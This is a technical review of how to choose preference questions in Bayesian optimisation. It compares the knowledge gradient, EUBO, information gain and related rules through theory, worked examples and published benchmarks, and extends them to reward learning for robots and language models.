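For noisy pairwise comparisons over a finite list of options, Astudillo and colleagues prove that EUBO's expected shortfall is $o(1/n)$, meaning that it tends to zero even when multiplied by the number of questions $n$. The proof assumes that no two options tie. It also assumes that the answers either have a constant error rate below one half, or follow a model such as the logistic or probit with every utility gap between two fixed positive limits, $\delta$ and $\Delta$.

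Their proof tracks the entropy of the system's beliefs about the decision maker's complete ranking. If each answer is right with probability at least $a$, the question that EUBO selects should lower this entropy by at least

$$2\,\big(1-h(a)\big)\,\frac{\delta}{(M-1)\,\Delta}\;p$$

bits, where $h(a)$ is the entropy of an answer that is right with probability $a$. The entropy starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so the expected values of $p$ must add up to a finite total over all questions. The expected shortfall is at most $\Delta$ times the expected value of $p$, and it never rises. It must therefore fall faster than $1/n$.

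The guaranteed progress can be very slow, and it is about 18 times smaller with a 40% error rate than with 10%. The guarantee disappears in a continuous space, where $M$ is infinite and neighbouring outcomes can have almost equal utilities. Even on a finite list, a Gaussian process allows arbitrarily small gaps between utilities, so the theorem doesn't cover the usual combination of a Gaussian process with logistic or probit answers, which Astudillo and colleagues use in their experiments. The theorem also assumes exact updating and doesn't cover the exact knowledge gradient.

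### Ways to look further ahead

The remedy that needs the least computation is to score a block of repeats of the same question. Frazier and Powell's rule, KG(\*), finds the number of repeats with the highest average value per question and uses that average as the score. For A and B, the best block has four questions, with an average of 0.053, so the system would start asking.

Repeating a pairwise query $n$ times has $n+1$ possible results, one for each number of answers in favour of the first option. A program therefore needs $n+1$ searches for the best recommendation, instead of the two needed for a single question. Under Gaussian beliefs and the probit model, it must also integrate numerically over the difference $u(x)-u(y)$ for each result. This computation is manageable, but KG(\*) assumes that the budget is large enough to complete the block of repeated questions, and it doesn't evaluate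 combinations of different questions.

Powell and Ryzhov suggest a simpler version that scores one measurement as if it were $\theta$ times as precise, where $\theta$ is adjustable. For comparisons, a program could replace the error variance $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2/\theta$ in Wu and Gardner's formula. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives the exact one-step rule. As $\theta$ grows, the score approaches its value for error-free answers, and the pair with the highest EUBO maximises that value. A practitioner could tune $\theta$ in simulations with the planned number of questions.

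A *multi-step tree* lets the next question depend on the answer to the current one. It would find the better plan in the example with four types, but the tree grows quickly. With 100 outcomes, looking one question ahead requires considering 9,900 hypothetical answers, and looking two ahead requires considering about 98 million sequences of questions and answers.

In a continuous space, a program can extend the one-shot method by optimising all the questions and recommendations in the tree together. Looking $h$ questions ahead with $d$ inputs means optimising $(3 \times 2^h - 2)\,d$ variables. For six inputs, that is 24 variables for one question, 60 for two and 132 for three. These numbers are modest, but the beliefs after several answers have no formula as simple as the one for a single answer.

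Full sequential planning treats the elicitation as a *partially observed decision process*, as Boutilier proposed in 2002. The hidden state is the utility function, and the system's knowledge of it is a belief $b$. At each step the system either recommends an outcome or pays $c_q$ to ask question $q$. The value of the best plan satisfies

$$G(b) = \max\Big\{\max_x \mathbb{E}_b[u(x)],\;\; \max_q \Big(-c_q + \sum_r P(r \mid q,b)\,G(b_{q,r})\Big)\Big\}$$

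where $b_{q,r}$ is the belief after answer $r$. The one-step rule replaces $G$ on the right with the value of recommending immediately.

Planning ahead helps partly because the system can stop early when the answers go the wrong way. Suppose each question about A and B costs 0.05 and 40% of the answers are wrong:

| Plan | Average number of questions | Gain before costs | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
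| Recommend A immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Ask four times | 4 | 0.211 | 0.011 |
| Ask until "A" leads by one or "B" leads by four | 3.6 | 0.364 | 0.186 |

The last plan usually ends after one answer and uses the questions it saves in cases where B still looks promising. It is easy to evaluate because a single number, the lead of B over A, describes the belief. For 100 outcomes with jointly normal utilities, a belief has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, so solving the equation exactly is infeasible.

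### When to stop asking

The one-step stopping rule is to ask while $V$ exceeds the cost of a question. With 10% errors and a cost of 0.2, the system asks about A and B because $V$ is 1.07. If the answer is "A", the next question has a decision value of zero, so the system stops and recommends A. If the answer is "B", asking again is worth 0.34, so the system repeats the question. It stops if the second answer is also "B", while an "A" returns the beliefs to where they started.

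If the beliefs and the cost are right, this rule never asks a question it shouldn't. Whenever $V$ exceeds the cost, asking once and then stopping is better than stopping now. It can only stop too early, as it does with 40% errors. A program can check for this by calculating what it would be worth to know the whole utility function:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x u(x)\big] - \max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)]$$

No series of questions can be worth more, so the system can safely stop if this upper limit is below the cost of one question. If $V$ is below that cost but the limit is well above it, a block of questions or a multi-step tree is worth trying before stopping. For A and B the limit is 1.5, so a decision value of zero is no reason to stop.

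Setting the cost is harder. The time to answer a question is measured in seconds, but decision value is measured in utility, which has no natural unit when it is learned from comparisons. In the example with Gaussian beliefs and an error variance of 6, asking about the quiet and central flats has a decision value of 0.26. Rescaling the utilities so that the error variance is 1 lowers that value to 0.11. With a fixed cost of 0.2, the system would ask the question before the rescaling but stop after it, even though the tenant's preferences are the same.

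Haltia and colleagues partly avoid this by dividing each action's value by its cost. Rescaling the utilities multiplies all the ratios by the same number, so the system still chooses the same action. But the system can't use the ratio to decide when to stop, because that requires comparing the value of an answer with the cost of getting it.

When the outcomes have prices, money is the most convenient unit for measuring a question's value. If the tenant's answers suggest that lowering the monthly rent by £50 adds 0.1 to a flat's utility, a question with a decision value of 0.02 is worth about £10 a month. The practitioner can compare that with the value of the tenant's time. The conversion requires questions in which the rent varies, and it assumes that utility changes steadily with rent over the relevant range. *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems* uses money similarly to choose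 among simulated designs. Its objective is to maximise the expected net present value of the decision, because statistical significance is only indirectly linked to financial significance.

Without prices, the system can include the effort of answering questions in a comparison. It could ask whether the tenant would rather take one flat now or get a slightly better one after 20 more questions. This puts that effort on the same scale as the utilities, although people may be poor at predicting how tedious they will find the questions.

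A fixed budget of questions requires no unit of utility, because the system asks the best question it can find until the budget runs out. But whoever sets the budget must judge what an answer is worth before seeing any of them. A threshold such as 1% of the utility gap between two familiar outcomes also does not depend on how utility is scaled, but someone still has to decide that a gain of that size is worth the decision maker's time.

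## Testing the rule against other ways of choosing questions

There are several alternatives to the knowledge gradient for choosing questions, and most of them optimise something other than the expected utility of the final recommendation.

### What each rival optimises

*Information gain* scores a question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the whole utility function. Machine-learning researchers often call this rule BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) credits the usual formula to Houlsby and colleagues. Let $p$ be the probability that the decision maker picks $x$ over $y$ under a given utility function. Then

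$$\mathrm{BALD}(x,y) = h\big(\mathbb{E}[p \mid D]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p) \mid D\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term measures how hard it is to predict the answer. The second measures how much of that difficulty comes from the decision maker's own errors, which would remain even if the system knew the utility function. If a question compares an option with itself, both terms equal one bit and the score is zero. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) proves that no question scores lower. With a constant error rate of 10%, the second term is 0.47 bits for any two different options, so no question can score higher than 0.53 bits.

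*Entropy search* asks only about the location of the best outcome. If $x^{\text{best}}$ is the decision maker's true favourite and $H$ is the entropy of the system's beliefs about it, the score is

$$\mathrm{ES}(x,y) = H(x^{\text{best}} \mid D) - \sum_r P(r \mid x,y,D)\; H(x^{\text{best}} \mid D, x, y, r)$$

In the earlier four-option example, BALD would select the question comparing C and D, but that question scores zero under entropy search because neither option could be the favourite. Nguyen and colleagues adapted entropy search to preference questions in 2021 and called the method MPES.

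*Batch expected improvement*, or qEI, comes from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, where a program can measure several points at once. Siivola and colleagues applied it to comparisons in 2021. It scores a pair by

$$\mathrm{qEI}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\,\max\{u(x),u(y)\} - I,\; 0\,\} \mid D\big]$$

where $I$ is the highest posterior expected utility among the outcomes in earlier questions. The outcome that attains it is the *incumbent*. A variant called qNEI also allows for uncertainty about the utilities of the earlier outcomes.

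*Thompson sampling* draws two utility functions at random from the current beliefs and pairs the best outcome under one with the best outcome under the other. *Random* selection ignores the beliefs and provides a baseline for the other rules.

These rules can disagree. In one example, a tenant who answers questions without error is choosing among a second-floor flat, a nearly identical third-floor flat, and a cottage.

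| | Second floor | Third floor | Cottage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the second floor | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prefers the third floor | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Prefers the cottage | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |

The third-floor flat has the highest expected utility, 7.8. Suppose it appeared in an earlier question, so that $I = 7.8$. The rules then treat the three possible questions as follows:

| Question | V | Information | qEI | Chance under Thompson sampling | Chance at random |
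|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second or third floor? | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 1.76 | 50% | 33% |
| Second floor or cottage? | 1.8 | 0.72 bits | 1.80 | 25% | 33% |
| Third floor or cottage? | 1.8 | 0.72 bits | 1.80 | 25% | 33% |

Both information rules select the question about the two floors, because its answer is the least predictable. The rules give the same scores here because each type of tenant has a different favourite. But a tenant who gets the wrong floor loses only 1, while one who wants the cottage and gets the third-floor flat loses 9. Entropy search concentrates on the options that could be best, but it doesn't account for how much a tenant would lose from a wrong choice.

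Thompson sampling selects a question about the cottage only half the time, assuming that it draws again when both samples have the same favourite. Random selection chooses one two-thirds of the time. Expected improvement chooses a good question, but only by a narrow margin.

### Why expected improvement can stall

Astudillo and colleagues point out that EUBO and expected improvement are closely related. The incumbent's value $I$ is the same for every pair, so subtracting it from EUBO doesn't change which pair scores highest:

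$$\mathrm{EUBO}(x,y) - I = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(x),u(y)\} - I \mid D\big]$$

Expected improvement differs from EUBO only in replacing negative values with zero. For the question about the two floors, a tenant who wants the cottage gets at most 1 from the pair, which is 6.8 below the incumbent. EUBO includes this shortfall, so the pair's margin over the incumbent is 0.4 rather than the 1.76 that expected improvement gives.

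Early in a session, $I$ is low, so most good pairs beat it and the two rules choose similar questions. Their choices diverge as the incumbent improves. If the incumbent's utility is known exactly, pairing it with a new option $y$ has an expected improvement of $\mathbb{E}[\max\{u(y)-I,0\}]$. Replacing the incumbent with another new option can't lower this score and will usually raise it, so the rule avoids pairs that include the incumbent.

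This makes sense when the system measures utilities directly, because measuring the incumbent again wouldn't reveal a better option. With comparisons, the system learns whether a new option is an improvement largely by comparing it with the incumbent. If it compares new options only with each other, it may learn which is better without learning whether either improves on the incumbent.

Astudillo and colleagues prove that this can go on forever. We can picture the options in their proof as a tenant's current flat, a basement that is certainly worse, and two flats in a new building. The new building is either good or bad, and the probabilities below satisfy the proof's conditions.

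| | Basement | Present flat | New flat 1 | New flat 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good building, flat 1 better | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Good building, flat 2 better | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Bad building, flat 1 better | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.35 |
| Bad building, flat 2 better | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.35 |

The present flat is the incumbent, with a known utility of zero. Comparing the two new flats has an expected improvement of 0.30, while comparing either of them with the present flat has 0.225, so the rule selects the question about the two new flats. The answer is evidence about which new flat is better, but the probability that the building is good stays at 0.3.

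The same thing happens in every later round. Even if the system became certain that flat 1 was the better of the two, that flat's expected utility would be 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, so the system would still recommend the present flat. The average loss stays at 0.3 however many questions the system asks.

EUBO scores a comparison between the two new flats at −0.05 and a comparison between either one and the present flat at 0.225, so it selects the latter. If the answers are error-free, the first reveals whether the building is good, and one more question finds the better flat. With errors it takes longer, but the convergence theorem for EUBO on finite lists covers this case, so the expected loss tends to zero.

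A test on Alpine1, a standard function with seven inputs, shows the same problem in a continuous space. Astudillo and colleagues began with several comparisons between one option close to the optimum and randomly chosen alternatives. Expected improvement made little progress from this starting point, while EUBO improved steadily. A company is in a similar position when it wants to improve a product whose performance it already knows well.

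### The 2023 comparison

Astudillo and colleagues also compared EUBO with qEI, qNEI, Thompson sampling, MPES and random questions on six problems:

| Problem | Inputs | Source of the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 6 | Standard test function |
| Alpine1 | 7 | Standard test function |
| Hartmann | 6 | Standard test function |
| Car cab design | 7 | Engineering test problem |
| Sushi | 4 | People's preferences among 100 kinds of sushi |
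| Animation | 5 | 100 human judgements of which animation looks more like fire |

Each run started with four random questions per input, and the rule then chose 150 more. The researchers repeated the sushi and animation runs 100 times and the others 50 times. They measured *simple regret*, the gap in true utility between the best possible option and the one with the highest posterior mean.

With two options per question, EUBO did best on every problem except the car cab. Expected improvement came second overall and Thompson sampling third. Expected improvement often improved as quickly as EUBO at first and then levelled off, as we would expect from the argument about the incumbent.

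With four options per question, EUBO did best on all six problems and needed fewer questions to reach a given regret than it did with pairs. The other rules improved too, but EUBO seemed to benefit most. Going from four options to six gave a smaller and less consistent improvement. Siivola and colleagues had found only a marginal benefit from adding options to each question.

These simulations counted questions without measuring the effort of answering them, so they don't show whether larger questions save the decision maker time. Choosing the best of four options provides up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a pairwise query, but the decision maker has to consider twice as many options. In the exoskeleton example, they would have to walk with four gaits instead of two.

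The average time to choose each question varied between problems:

| Rule | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| qEI | 5.9 to 8.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.4 to 9.5 |
| EUBO | 7.2 to 12.4 |
| qNEI | 7.2 to 11.4 |
| MPES | 12.7 to 24.8 |

MPES is slow because it has to approximate an integral over the possible locations of the best option. EUBO takes about as long to choose a question as the participants in the Meta pilots took to answer one. A program can hide most of this delay by working out the next question for each possible answer while the decision maker is still thinking.

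### The 2026 comparison

The 2023 tests included EUBO but not the exact knowledge gradient for noisy comparisons. Wu and Gardner tested that in 2026 on six functions with two to seven inputs. In each run, they asked four initial questions per input and then 100 more, and they averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They set the noise separately for each function so that comparisons among the top 1% of options would be wrong 10% of the time in one set of tests and 30% in the other.

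Wu and Gardner compared the exact rule with only three alternatives: EUBO, random questions and LogEI. The exact rule did best on all but one of the functions at the lower noise level, and it beat nearly all the alternatives at the higher level. LogEI maximises the logarithm of expected improvement, which is easier to optimise numerically than expected improvement itself. Wu and Gardner used its batch version without adapting it to comparisons, and they describe it as competitive with both EUBO and the exact rule.

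That is surprising after the failures of expected improvement in 2023. One possible reason is that these tests did not start with a well-known incumbent, the condition that makes the rule stall. Another is that some of the earlier trouble was numerical. When few options are likely to beat the incumbent, expected improvement is close to zero almost everywhere, which makes it hard to optimise. Taking logarithms fixes this without affecting the proof, because the pair with the highest expected improvement also has the highest logarithm. No experiment here separates the two explanations.

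The exact rule's lead over EUBO is also less well supported than EUBO's lead in 2023, because it comes from 20 runs per function instead of 50 or 100. In the Levy example with error-free answers, EUBO finished slightly ahead. Results for functions with the same name are not always comparable. For Ackley, Wu and Gardner searched a range about 16 times as wide in each dimension as the one in the 2023 tests.

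### How far the benchmarks apply to people

In both sets of tests, a computer supplied the answers. The sushi and animation problems used data from people, but only to build a utility function that the computer then used to answer the questions. A simulated decision maker doesn't get tired, change its mind or find two options impossible to compare.

The simulated errors also had the form that the models assumed. Astudillo and colleagues generated logistic errors and fitted a logistic model, and Wu and Gardner did the same with probit errors and a probit model. The models still had to estimate the size of the errors relative to the utilities. In the simulations by Lin and colleagues, EUBO also did well when the error rate was constant, so its success doesn't depend on one particular error curve. But in all these simulations, the errors in different answers were independent.

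The measure of success, simple regret at the highest posterior mean, also favours the knowledge gradient, because the rule is designed to reduce it with the next question. BALD is designed to learn the whole utility function and could do so very well while scoring badly on this measure. Neither set of tests included BALD or checked how well the models predicted preferences between other options. The tests support using the knowledge gradient or EUBO to find one good option, but they don't show which rule produces the most useful general model of a person's preferences.

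### Learning a question rule from simulated sessions

*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to choose questions using many simulated decision makers. The network takes in the answers so far and scores each candidate pair. After each question in training, it receives a reward equal to the highest utility among all the options shown so far. Once trained, it needs no Gaussian process, and in the synthetic tests it chose questions about 12 times faster than the fastest Gaussian process rule.

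Because the training covers whole sessions, the network can learn to choose questions that help only later. A *discount factor* sets how much the later rewards count. In a test with one input, a low discount factor gave faster progress at first but worse results over the full session. The same trade-off applies to the one-step rule when it misses a useful sequence of questions.

On three standard functions that were not in the training data, the network had lower regret than EUBO, qEI, qNEI, Thompson sampling, MPES and random questions. It also did best overall at tuning machine-learning models, closely followed by qNEI. On preference data it came second for candy and third for sushi, where Zhang and colleagues name qNEI and MPES as its main competitors. EUBO had beaten both methods on the sushi problem in 2023.

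The change in ranking may be related to how success was measured. Zhang and colleagues judged each rule by the best option it had shown, even if the system had not identified that option as the best. The results for candy and sushi also varied a lot between runs. The network's results are promising for sessions where waiting is a problem, but each number of inputs requires a separate network, and the network could perform poorly for a decision maker unlike those in the training data.

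### Where to search and what to reuse

With many inputs, where a program looks for questions can matter more than how it scores them. Menn and colleagues compared global rules, including EUBO, with local methods, which search only near a promising option. One local method, TuRPBO, keeps a *trust region* around the best option so far. It enlarges the region after a series of successes, shrinks it after a series of failures, and chooses questions inside it by EUBO or Thompson sampling. Local methods did better on complicated functions with many inputs, but global methods remained competitive on smooth functions and with fewer inputs.

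TuRPBO also found the best settings in two simulated walking and hopping tasks with 33 and 102 inputs, starting from the best of several random settings. Purely local methods were less reliable without a promising start. These results, averaged over ten runs, suggest that a practitioner with dozens of inputs and a reasonable existing design should search locally, starting from that design. They are not evidence against EUBO as a score, since a local method can use it too.

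EUBO usually selects two new options each time, which can make the model harder to fit. After $T$ such questions there are $2T$ options but only $T$ answers, and each answer compares only the two options in its pair. Information about how the pairs compare with one another therefore has to come from the Gaussian process prior. *Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the Laplace approximation numerically unstable.

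Shao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of linking the questions on 11 problems with 5 to 20 inputs. Each new question reused an option from the previous one, and EUBO chose the other option. After 50 questions, the linked version was significantly worse on seven problems, though one of those differences was negligible, and significantly better on none. Correcting how the program fits the model worked better. The correction stabilised the most probable utilities without shrinking the uncertainty that EUBO uses. It improved the result on five problems by 10% to 24% and made none significantly worse in the main tests.

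Reusing an option can still help when options are expensive to produce. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* compared three versions of EUBO after the same number of experiments. The version that compared each new option with the best one so far had an average performance of 0.85. The version that compared each new option with the previous one and the version that compared two new options both averaged 0.83. The differences are small, but reusing an option allows about twice as many comparisons per experiment. Shao and colleagues gave every method the same number of questions, so reuse had no such advantage in their tests. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* reuses the previous option to save production costs and demonstrates the method on a real food-extrusion task.

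Shao and colleagues took their way of linking questions from a method by Xu and colleagues that has a *regret bound*, which limits how fast the total shortfall of the options shown can grow. Xu and colleagues proved the first such bound for preferential Bayesian optimisation in 2024, and *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gives near-optimal ones. Shao and colleagues tested only the linking, not the full method. Menn and colleagues left the full method out of their comparison because, they say, it needs direct measurements of utility to set its parameters. A regret bound is most useful when every option tried has consequences for the decision maker, but it doesn't show that a method will make the best recommendation after 50 questions.

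### Experiments with robots and human judges

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* also describes experiments in which people judged real robots. The method used EUBO to choose a new setting and compared it with the best one so far. If a trial crashed or the person strongly disliked it, the program recorded it as worse than every successful trial.

Three people each used 15 trials to tune a quadcopter's backflip, starting from the same settings. One ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one. In another experiment, a person tuned the steering of a small balancing robot on a ramp and a figure-eight course. These experiments show that EUBO can be practical with human judges and two to four settings, but they didn't compare it with any other rule.

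The only hardware comparison used a motor-driven pendulum that had to swing up and balance. The researchers counted how often it failed in 20 trials:

| Version | EUBO with crash reports | Ordinary EUBO | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an added weight | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| With an added weight | 6 | 8 | 12 |

Ordinary EUBO failed in 16 of 40 trials and random search in 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crash reports reduced the failures to 10, which suggests that richer answers mattered more than the choice of question. The count also covers failures during the search, so a method could have few failures without finding the best final setting.

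### The case for information gain

Using the knowledge gradient requires specifying which decision the answers will inform. But a company might learn a customer's preferences this year and use them next year to choose among products that don't exist yet. Information about the whole utility function is useful for a wider range of decisions.

Information gain also measures a question's value for a decision, but a different decision from the one used by the knowledge gradient. Suppose the system's final task is to state a probability for each candidate utility function, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best strategy is to report its actual beliefs, and the expected increase in its score from one more question equals the BALD score. BALD is therefore the right one-step rule when the aim is an accurate model of preferences and errors that lower the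 logarithmic score by the same amount are equally important.

Information gain can also make questions easier, because it gives low scores to close comparisons that the decision maker is likely to get wrong. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared it with *volume removal*, an older rule that chooses questions to rule out as many candidate functions as possible. In user studies with two simulated tasks and a physical robot, information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The study did not include the knowledge gradient. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, where the aim was to find the best design, information gain did only slightly worse than EUBO. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses information gain to choose questions.

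The main objection is that much of this information may never affect any decision. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) note in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that different parameters can describe the same preferences, and that different preferences can lead to the same behaviour. Their rule chooses questions only to distinguish between utility functions with different consequences, such as different rankings of the options. It did better than ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, a language task with real data, and an assistive robotics task where the learned preferences had to carry over to a new setting. The robotics result matters most here because information gain should have its strongest advantage when the learned preferences are reused.

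Uncertainty about the later decision doesn't rule out the knowledge gradient either. If the system might face decision $j$ with probability $w_j$, it can average the decision values:

$$\bar V(q) = \sum_j w_j\, V_j(q)$$

In the four-option example, suppose A and B have a chance $s$ of being unavailable when the system makes its recommendation. Asking about A and B is then worth $1.5(1-s)$, and asking about C and D is worth $0.5s$. Asking about C and D is better only if $s$ is above 75%, but BALD would choose that question first whatever the value of $s$.

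Averaging requires a separate search for the best recommendation under each possible decision, so ten decisions take roughly ten times as much computation. It also requires a list of those decisions with at least rough probabilities. If a practitioner can't supply that list, BALD is a reasonable default.

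## Using the rule to learn rewards for AI systems

When a person's answers teach a robot or a language model how to behave, the final choice is a *policy*, a rule for acting in every situation the system might meet, rather than one flat for a tenant. Researchers usually call the hidden utility function a *reward function* in this setting. It gives a number to each action in each state, or to each response to a prompt. A pairwise query typically shows two short recordings of behaviour, called *trajectories*, or two responses to the same prompt.

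Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if the reward function is $R$. The decision value of a question becomes

$$V(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q, D)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\,J_R(\pi) \mid D, q, r\,] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\,J_R(\pi) \mid D\,]$$

The formula has the same structure as before, but the inner maximisation is much harder because finding the best policy means solving a planning problem or doing a full training run.

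### Planning with the average reward

A policy's total reward is a sum, so its average over the possible reward functions equals its total under the average reward function. Cohn, Durfee and Singh use this in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty* for a robot that knows how its actions affect the world and is uncertain only about rewards. The robot can plan as if the average reward function were the true one, so each possible answer requires solving only one ordinary planning problem, which makes the calculation manageable in small problems.

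Suppose the reward is also linear in known features, such as rooms cleaned and minutes of noise, so that $R(s,a) = w \cdot \varphi(s,a)$ with unknown weights $w$. If $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected total of each feature under policy $\pi$, then $J_R(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ and

$$V(q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q, D)\,\max_\pi \bar w_r \cdot \mu(\pi) - \max_\pi \bar w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the weights now and $\bar w_r$ is their mean after answer $r$. The inner maximisation uses nothing else about the posterior.

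For example, a cleaning robot can vacuum, which is worth 10 minus four times the weight on noise, or sweep, which is worth 6. The noise weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. Its mean is 1.5, so vacuuming has an expected value of 4 and the robot sweeps. It would vacuum only if the mean fell below 1. The question "vacuum or sweep?" therefore has these decision values:

| Wrong answers | Mean noise weight after "vacuum" | Value of vacuuming after "vacuum" | V |
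|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 0 |

If the weights have a normal distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, Wu and Gardner's look-ahead formula carries over. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the feature totals of the two trajectories. Under the probit model,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,w \mid \text{first preferred}\,] = \bar w + \frac{S\delta}{v}\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad v = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}S\delta+\sigma^2}, \quad t = \frac{\bar w \cdot \delta}{v}$$

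A program can compute this mean and its counterpart for the other answer at almost no cost, then plan once for each.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh point out in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* that the shortcut fails when the reward isn't linear in the unknown parameters. For example, if a goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor, its mean location is the middle, where there is never a goal. The program has to average the reward functions instead, which gives half the reward at each end.

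*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that a system should never use a query to learn the reward of a state that every policy has to pass through. That reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so learning it can't change which policy is best.

The two trajectory clips with the highest EUBO may also make a poor question. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) shows that among all questions with $k$ possible answers, it is enough to consider those that ask which of $k$ decisions the person prefers. Here the decisions are policies. Nobody can inspect a whole policy, so people judge clips that last a second or two. The system couldn't adopt a clip as its final decision, so the theorem that justifies EUBO doesn't apply.

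### A language model with a penalty for change

A penalty used in language-model training removes the search over policies. The trainer rewards good responses but subtracts this penalty when the model moves away from a *reference model*, usually the version from before this stage of training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective. The score below is derived from that objective and is not a published rule for choosing questions.

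Take one prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives response $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ the same probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward function, so averaging over reward functions again leaves only the mean reward $\bar r(y)$. The trainer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\bar r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

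Now define

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms of the second equation gives $\bar r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and its value is

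$$F(\bar r) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

This is a log-average of exponentiated mean rewards. The decision value follows by averaging over prompts $x$:

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_r P(r \mid q, D)\,F(\bar r_{x,r}) - F(\bar r_x)\Big]$$

where $\bar r_x$ lists the present mean rewards of the responses to prompt $x$, and $\bar r_{x,r}$ lists them after answer $r$.

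Suppose the reference model gives two responses with equal probability and both have a mean reward of zero. Learning which response is preferred would raise its mean reward to 1 and lower the other's to −1.

| Penalty strength β | Chance of the preferred response after training | V |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 0.93 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.05 |

A stronger penalty makes this question less valuable because it limits how much the model can change in response to the answer. When $\beta$ is large, any question's $V$ is roughly $1/(2\beta)$ times the expected rise in the variance of mean rewards across the reference model's responses.

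The penalty also affects which questions have zero value. Suppose one response has a mean reward of 3 and the other 0, and an answer would move the first to 4 or 2 with equal probability. Without a penalty, $V$ is zero because the first response stays best either way. With $\beta = 1$, $V$ is 0.024 because the trained model adjusts how often it gives each response. Any question whose answer would change the gaps between mean rewards has some value, so the one-step rule can no longer be left unable to choose because every question scores exactly zero.

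Estimating the log-average is still difficult because there are far too many possible responses to list, and a few rare ones can dominate the average. Suppose one response in a thousand has a mean reward of 10, the rest have a mean reward of zero, and $\beta = 1$. The true log-average is 3.1, but a sample of 16 responses from the reference model will miss the rare one 98% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

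The program also needs the mean reward of every sampled response after each hypothetical answer. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 120,000 possible pairs, and scoring them all requires 3.84 billion look-ahead means. A Gaussian model of the reward has a formula for these means, but a neural network does not. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the best policy, which real training may not do.

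### Early work on robots and simulated tasks

Reward learning used decision value to choose questions before it was applied to language models. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) adapted Viappiani and Boutilier's expected utility of selection, later named EUBO. The system shows an expert one new trajectory at a time, and the expert compares it with the best so far. A trajectory's utility is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of the shares of time spent in each kind of situation. The system scores a candidate policy by the EUBO of its trajectory and the best so far, averaged over the trajectories that the policy might produce.

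Computing this average over weight vectors took too much computation, so they made two approximations. The answers so far leave a region of possible weight vectors, which the new comparison would split in two. They used a support vector machine to find a single vector to represent each part, and used its objective value to estimate how probable that part was. This made the score practical to compute, but the guarantees of the original criterion no longer applied.

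Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a car that has to climb a hill and on a simulated cancer treatment, with a program supplying the expert's preferences. On both tasks, their system needed only 15 rounds, with one comparison per round, to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration of good behaviour. This shows that a little feedback can be enough on small problems. But the only other method they compared it with was a general-purpose optimiser, so the result doesn't show that this way of choosing questions is better than other active rules.

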